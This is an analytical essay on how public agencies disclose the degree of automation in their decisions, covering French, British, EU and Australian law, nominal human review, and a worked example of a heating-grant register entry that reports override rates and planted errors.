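A public can approve a pretence in advance through a general rule. For example, parliament could allow care robots to seem human to people with dementia if their families know, the patients agreed while they were able to, and each care home publicly discloses that it uses such robots. A patient might still believe that a person is sitting with her, but the public would know what was going on in care homes and could change the rule. Patients in medical trials similarly agree beforehand that they may get a placebo, without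 knowing whether they will.

A general rule also meets a condition that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues set for any such pretence. They accept that its benefits may sometimes outweigh the harm of deceiving people, but point out that nobody can weigh the two without knowing about the deception. If an agency hides the pretence from everyone, nobody can judge whether it is justified.

The rule should cover company and comfort, but not decisions. If a robot also decides when a patient gets painkillers, her belief that it is human could stop her from asking for a nurse who might decide differently. Designers sometimes delay an instant result because people distrust answers that come too quickly. A benefits agency could likewise hold back an automated refusal for three days so that the claimant would think somebody had considered her case. The delay might make the refusal less upsetting, but it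 would also hide from her that nobody had considered her case.

Kindness often doesn't require a false belief. In 2019, an American family were upset when a doctor told a patient through a video screen on a robot that he was close to death. The doctor was human, but the family objected to hearing such news from a machine in the room. A nurse could sit beside a patient and gently explain a prediction while being honest that a program made it. Benefits staff could likewise explain a decision kindly without claiming to have made it.

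A nominal reviewer improves the appearance of the process without changing who decides. Defenders of nominal review might say that the appearance of human judgement preserves people's faith in public institutions, and that the law protects appearances elsewhere. In the United States, for example, a judge must withdraw from a case if she seems biased, even if she is fair. But that rule does change who decides, because someone else takes over the case.

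The public also could not approve a general rule that lets an agency mislead it about who decides claims. If parliament passed such a rule openly, anyone who read it would stop believing the agency's assurances. If parliament passed it in secret, the public wouldn't have approved it. A rule might instead allow false assurances in two of 20 domains without naming the two. People might have approved that practice, but they could not have chosen automation for disability payments, because they wouldn't know whether disability payments were among the two.

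## How the degree of automation can be made public

Suppose a council uses software to help decide which households get a £300 winter heating grant. It could make the software's role public in four ways. It could state in each decision letter that software was involved, so that households know while they can still appeal. It could list its systems in a public register, which journalists and people who haven't applied yet can also read. It could publish the authorisation, such as the record of a council vote, to show who permitted the automation and for which decisions. It could also publish regularly updated statistics on what happens in practice, such as how many of the software's refusals officials reversed last winter.

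Each of these methods leaves something out. The notice reaches a household only after the council has adopted the system. The register doesn't explain why one family got nothing. As Crick observes, a general account of how a system works may do little to help people understand an individual case. The authorisation doesn't show what the council actually does, since the council may never use it or may go beyond it. Statistics can reveal drift, but they don't show whether anyone approved the arrangement.

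Most disclosure laws cover whether a system exists, which reveals little about how automated the decisions are. A voter who reads "We use software to help assess heating grants" can't tell whether the software or an official decides. The statement would be true if the program only added up an applicant's income, or if it refused her application and an official just signed the letter.

### French law

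A French law of October 2016 requires public bodies that base an individual decision on an algorithm to say so in the decision. On request, they must also give the person concerned the rules and main features of the processing. Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) report in *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* that the Senate added this notice requirement against the government's wishes. Senators feared that a right to ask about algorithms would be useless to people who didn't know one had been used.

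A French government decree, *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), requires the notice to state the algorithm's purpose and remind the person of her right to ask for more information. If she asks, the agency must tell her how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision. French law thus entitles a person to know the degree of automation, but doesn't require the agency to disclose it unless she asks.

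In 2018, Parliament added a penalty for omitting the notice. A Senate committee wanted to annul any algorithm-based decision that lacked it. The government's amendment, *Amendement n° 10* (Assemblée nationale, 2018), restricted this to decisions based solely on an algorithm. The government argued that the notice could count as a substantial safeguard under the GDPR only for those decisions. The penalty has applied since July 2020.

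Opponents of the 2018 law took it to France's Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation before it takes effect. They argued that a public body that lets an algorithm decide alone gives up its power to judge individual situations, and that nobody would know the rules a self-learning system was applying. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018) upheld the provision, because the algorithm could apply only rules and criteria that the administration had set in advance. It also relied on three conditions for basing a decision on an algorithm alone:

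- The decision must carry the notice, and the agency must explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it can't do so without revealing a protected secret, the algorithm may not decide alone.
- The person must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not rely solely on the algorithm when it reconsiders the case. A court can also demand the algorithm's characteristics.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as information about someone's ethnic origin, political opinions or health.

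The Council added that the agency must understand the system well enough to explain in detail how it handled the person's case. The agency therefore can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

The condition about health data would prevent France from fully automating most disability assessments, even if its voters wanted to. Under the condition about secrets, a French agency can't let an algorithm decide alone while hiding how it works. If an official takes part in the decision, the agency can keep the secret, and the penalty for leaving out the notice no longer clearly applies. The secrecy condition and the notice penalty therefore both give agencies a reason to add a nominal reviewer.

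French courts have further weakened the notice duty. Ducros and colleagues studied 163 rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 that cited the duty. All but two concerned welfare payments, and most were about demands to repay benefits. France's family benefits offices use a risk score to choose whom to investigate, and a sworn official then decides whether the claimant owes money. Claimants argued that the repayment demand should have mentioned the score. This argument succeeded only once, in a December 2022 housing aid case in Cergy-Pontoise.

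The courts nearly always reasoned that the algorithm had selected the claimant for a check and the official had made the decision. This describes the division of work accurately, and Britain's Universal Credit trial divides it in the same way. But it leaves the claimant without a notice about the selection, which software did influence. Ducros and colleagues suggest that claimants might do better to challenge the selection as a decision in its own right.

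In five rulings, courts faulted claimants for not proving that an algorithm had played a part, although the agency had never told them so. In 37 rulings, the court treated the notice that an algorithm was used as a formality whose absence doesn't make a decision unlawful. The Tribunal du stationnement payant's *Fiche d'analyse de la décision* records the same conclusion about a parking charge in Lyon, that the missing notice affected neither the procedure nor the debt.

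One lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, represented the claimant in 90 per cent of the cases. The rulings therefore mainly show how courts respond to one argument in one kind of dispute, and can't show how often French agencies leave out the notice. Members of Parliament have also had trouble finding this out. In *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, the MP Paula Forteza had to submit a written question to the minister asking whether the family benefits office was complying.

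Asking for information directly hasn't worked much better. In 2023, researchers at the same university requested details of 14 algorithms used by public bodies and companies, from a metro turnstile to a system that estimates the risk of tax fraud. They received six substantive replies, five of which were refusals. The sixth, from the public employment service, provided the source code of a program that prioritises jobseekers' emails. Fourteen requests is a small sample, but the researchers knew exactly which laws to cite, so an ordinary claimant would probably do no better.

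### Britain, the European Union and Australia

Britain uses a register to disclose how its government uses algorithmic tools. In February 2024, the government announced that central departments would have to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for describing these tools. Its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out who must comply. Departments publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public, according to the government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

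The register has grown quickly. It held more than 70 records in May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, and 125 by spring 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, by the research company Tesseract, counted 136 records from 73 public bodies by August. By the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the tools they had identified by March 2025, but this didn't cover the public bodies attached to departments, or tools that a department had overlooked. Nobody can say what share of the tools in use the 136 records cover, because there is no figure for the total.

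The front page of the UK government's register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, describes each tool in a line or two. It lists a mortgage calculator alongside "Risk assessment of Universal Credit Advances for fraud prevention". A claimant who reads that line can't tell whether the software can stop her advance or only flag it for someone to review.

According to a UK government press release, the full records also show how trained staff remain responsible for the final decision wherever civil servants use tools to make quicker decisions. The Australian disability agency similarly promised that real people would always approve plans. But a record can correctly describe a reviewer's duties without showing whether she ever changes an outcome.

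The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring organisations to disclose the degree of automation. Organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about people will have to tell those people that they are doing so. Article 86 also gives a person affected by such a decision a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in it. Ducros and colleagues thought it too early to study this right seriously, and the EU has since delayed the rules it depends on. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the duties for high-risk systems would now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A benefit claimant is therefore unlikely to get much help from Article 86 before December 2027.

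Australia's new duty takes effect on 10 December 2026. It covers government agencies and, in general, companies with an annual turnover above A$3 million. *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation* (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026) lists three conditions for the duty to apply. The organisation must have arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The decision must be likely to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The program must also use personal information about that person.

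An organisation that meets these tests has to describe the decisions in its privacy policy. Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026) explains that the policy must distinguish the kinds of decisions that programs make alone from the kinds they contribute to. Unlike the British list of tools, this distinction shows readers something about the degree of automation, but it groups a program that nearly always determines the result with one that officials often overrule.

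On 30 September, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) announced its final guidance in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). A program contributes "substantially" if it is a key factor in a person's decision, according to the law firm Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026). The guidance generally treats the outputs of machine-learning and generative systems as substantial contributions to significant decisions, unless people exercise extensive oversight and control over them. This exception could leave out systems whose human involvement is overstated. For example, a bank that wrongly believes its loan officers check every score thoroughly might conclude in good faith that it has nothing to disclose.

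The French and Australian duties also carry different consequences for organisations that ignore them. In France, a claimant can ask a court to annul a fully automated decision that lacks the notice. In Australia, the organisation may face civil penalties, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026). But the Australian claimant gets no notice in her own letter and would have to find the privacy policy herself.

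In the OAIC's research, 89 per cent of Australians thought they should have a right to know when an automated decision that could affect them uses their personal information, and 86 per cent thought the government should publicly report any technology it uses to inform decisions. Agreeing with such statements takes little effort, so the figures don't show how many people would read a report. But they do make it hard for an agency to claim that nobody minds if it doesn't disclose its use of automation.

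### What Australian agencies disclosed

The Freedom of Information Act already required Australian agencies to publish how they make decisions. In October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions under 64 statutes. It published the results in January 2026 as *Automated decision-making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. Only four agencies disclosed through the required publication scheme that they automated decisions. Another nine referred to automation without confirming that they used it, and ten didn't mention it.

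Besides the four agencies that disclosed their use of automation, the OAIC found two that were probably automating decisions, according to outside sources such as news articles. Its announcement explains that it had no evidence either way for the remaining 17, or 74 per cent of the agencies. Some of these may never have used their authority to automate decisions, so the 74 per cent figure doesn't show how many agencies were hiding automation.

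These figures differ slightly from the agency-by-agency results at the end of the report, which show three agencies, not two, with outside evidence of automation they hadn't disclosed. The following table uses counts from the agency-by-agency results.

| What the agency published | Outside evidence that it automates | No outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed that it automates decisions** | 3 | 1 |
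| **Mentioned automation without confirming it** | 2 | 7 |
| **Did not mention automation** | 1 | 9 |

On this count, the public couldn't tell whether 16 of the 23 agencies (70 per cent) automated decisions. The difference barely affects the main result, which is that Parliament had authorised automation in all 23 agencies, but outsiders could confirm or reasonably suspect its use in only six or seven. Reading the statutes alone would not have shown which agencies were using automation.

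Even the four agencies that disclosed automation weren't clear about how they used it. One was the health department, which also runs aged care assessments. The OAIC found that the department's web page gave basic information and brief examples. Weeks after the review, the department's assessors lost the power to override the algorithm that classifies older people's needs. This change mattered a great deal to applicants, but a page listing where automation could be used would not have needed correcting.

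A disclosure about AI can leave out other kinds of automation. One regulator stated on its website that it didn't use AI in decisions without human oversight, but the OAIC found evidence elsewhere that the regulator's online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may well have been true, because a fee calculator that follows fixed rules needn't involve AI. The OAIC therefore recommended that agencies disclose every type of automation, including simple calculators, together with the statute that permits it and a list of the decisions it is used for.

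Many Australian agencies have had to publish separate statements about AI since February 2025. But many of these statements are hard to find or uninformative, according to *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decisions.

### A register entry that shows who decides

None of these duties requires an agency to publish how often its officials change an outcome. A register could include this figure without becoming much longer. The council with the heating grants might publish the following entry, whose details are all invented.

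| Heating grant assessment | October 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|
| **What the software decides** | It approved 31,000 of 40,000 applications without review and proposed refusing 9,000 |
| **Who can change an outcome** | Any of 12 grants officers, before a refusal takes effect; an appeals officer afterwards |
| **Override rate** | 270 of 9,000 proposed refusals (3 per cent) |
| **Median review time** | 4 minutes; 2 per cent of reviews took under 30 seconds |
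| **Planted errors caught** | 132 of 150 wrong refusals (88 per cent); officers reversed none of 150 correct refusals |
| **Appeals** | 400, of which 24 changed the outcome |
| **Authorisation** | Vote of the full council, 12 May 2025; expires 11 May 2028 |
| **Last independent check** | June 2026, report published |

The register's front page might describe this system as "a tool to help assess heating grant applications". The entry shows that approvals are fully automated and, mainly through the planted errors, that officers have real influence over refusals.

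The entry also lets outsiders estimate how many mistakes get through. If officers catch 88 per cent of the software's wrong refusals, and all 270 reversals were corrections, the software wrongly proposed refusing about 307 households, and about 37 of them were still refused after review. A councillor could use that figure to argue for better software or a second review.

The entry gives the share of very short reviews as well as the median review time, because the median could be four minutes even if officers signed thousands of refusals within seconds. It also lists the 31,000 automatic approvals separately. If the council included them in the override rate, officers would seem to have changed less than 1 per cent of outcomes, although nobody had asked them to review most of the cases counted.

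When the authorisation expires in 2028, councillors can compare the latest entry with those of earlier winters to see whether officers still catch most of the planted errors.

### Objections to publishing more

Collecting these figures takes staff time. In the example, if a supervisor needs ten minutes to prepare each of the 300 test cases and officers spend four minutes on each, the test takes 70 hours. At £25 an hour it costs £1,750, in a scheme that pays out about £9.4 million. An office that refuses only 50 applications a year would spend far more per case and learn less. The margin of error on the share of planted errors caught is about 5 percentage points with 150 planted errors, but about 20 with ten. Small offices could pool their results with others that use the same software, or publish only the first three items and the authorisation.

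Overlapping duties add to the cost. In a submission to the OAIC, the Attorney-General's Department (2026) asked that agencies be allowed to meet their duties under privacy and freedom of information law with a single publication. This is reasonable if the publication meets the stricter requirement on each point. For example, a privacy policy covers only programs that use personal information, while the freedom of information duty may apply more widely.

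The department also warned that publishing technical details or algorithms could raise concerns about intellectual property, national security and fraud. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows exemptions, including for commercial interests and where disclosure would help people game a process. These are good reasons not to publish source code or the exact signs of fraud a system looks for. But the council's entry contains neither, and publishing an override rate wouldn't let a competitor rebuild the software.

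A supplier might still object that publishing a high override rate would put off other customers. Australia's new rule lets organisations withhold commercially confidential information only if disclosing it could harm commercial interests, and criticism alone isn't enough. A supplier could argue that losing customers is such a harm. Public bodies can avoid the dispute by making publication a condition of the contract. If no supplier accepts, councillors can decide whether they want the software on other terms.

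The worry about fraud is more justified in one respect, because a cheat can learn from the entry that nobody checks an approval before the council pays. The council could reduce the risk by checking a random sample of approvals afterwards and announcing that it does so, without revealing which ones.

Publishing a figure can also change how people work. If a newspaper mocks the council's 3 per cent override rate as rubber-stamping, managers may tell officers to reach 10 per cent. Officers would then have to reverse 630 more refusals. If those refusals were correct, the council would pay £189,000 to households that didn't qualify, while its register would make the officers look more independent. Managers who want the software to seem accurate could instead discourage officers from reversing refusals that are wrong.

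The planted cases help to expose both problems, because officers who reverse refusals to fill a quota will also reverse some of the 150 correct ones, and officers under pressure to agree will miss more of the errors. The council should publish these figures together and set no target for the override rate. Managers could still cheat by telling officers which cases were tests, so someone outside the office should prepare them.

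Most people will probably not read these disclosures, but they can still benefit if specialists do. Research in Britain found that the public may not actively look for information about algorithms, according to the Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes open government. But people liked having it available and wanted specialists to be able to examine it on their behalf. In the French cases, one lawyer with an interest in technology raised the notice duty in nearly all the disputes that Ducros and colleagues found. His clients can benefit from a disclosure even if only he reads it, though a safeguard that depends so heavily on one person is fragile.

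Notices in individual letters depend on ordinary readers understanding them, because nobody else will see the letter in time. They can be short: a household gets more useful information from "Software proposed this refusal. An officer reviewed it and could have changed it" than from a general statement that the council uses algorithms.

Someone has to check the figures an agency publishes, because specialists can do little with figures that are invented or miscounted. Australia's royal commission into Robodebt recommended that agencies make business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny. The government accepted the recommendation, but according to iTnews it was still developing its common framework for automated decisions in July 2026.

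An independent auditor can examine secret material without publishing it, which avoids much of the conflict with trade secrets and security. In the council's case, the auditor could compare the review times with the software's logs and the officers' working hours. If the average review also took four minutes, 9,000 reviews would take 600 hours. If the officers had spent only 100 hours on them, the published times would be wrong. The auditor could also ask agencies questions that outsiders can't answer. The OAIC didn't ask the 23 agencies whether they automated decisions, because it was testing what a member of the public could find out. An auditor with the power to demand records could have settled the 16 or 17 unknown cases.

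The auditor's independence depends on who appoints her. If the council's managers choose her and can decline to renew her contract, she has a reason to plant errors that officers will easily spot. The elected council could appoint her instead, for a fixed term, and require her to publish her findings before it votes on whether to renew the system.
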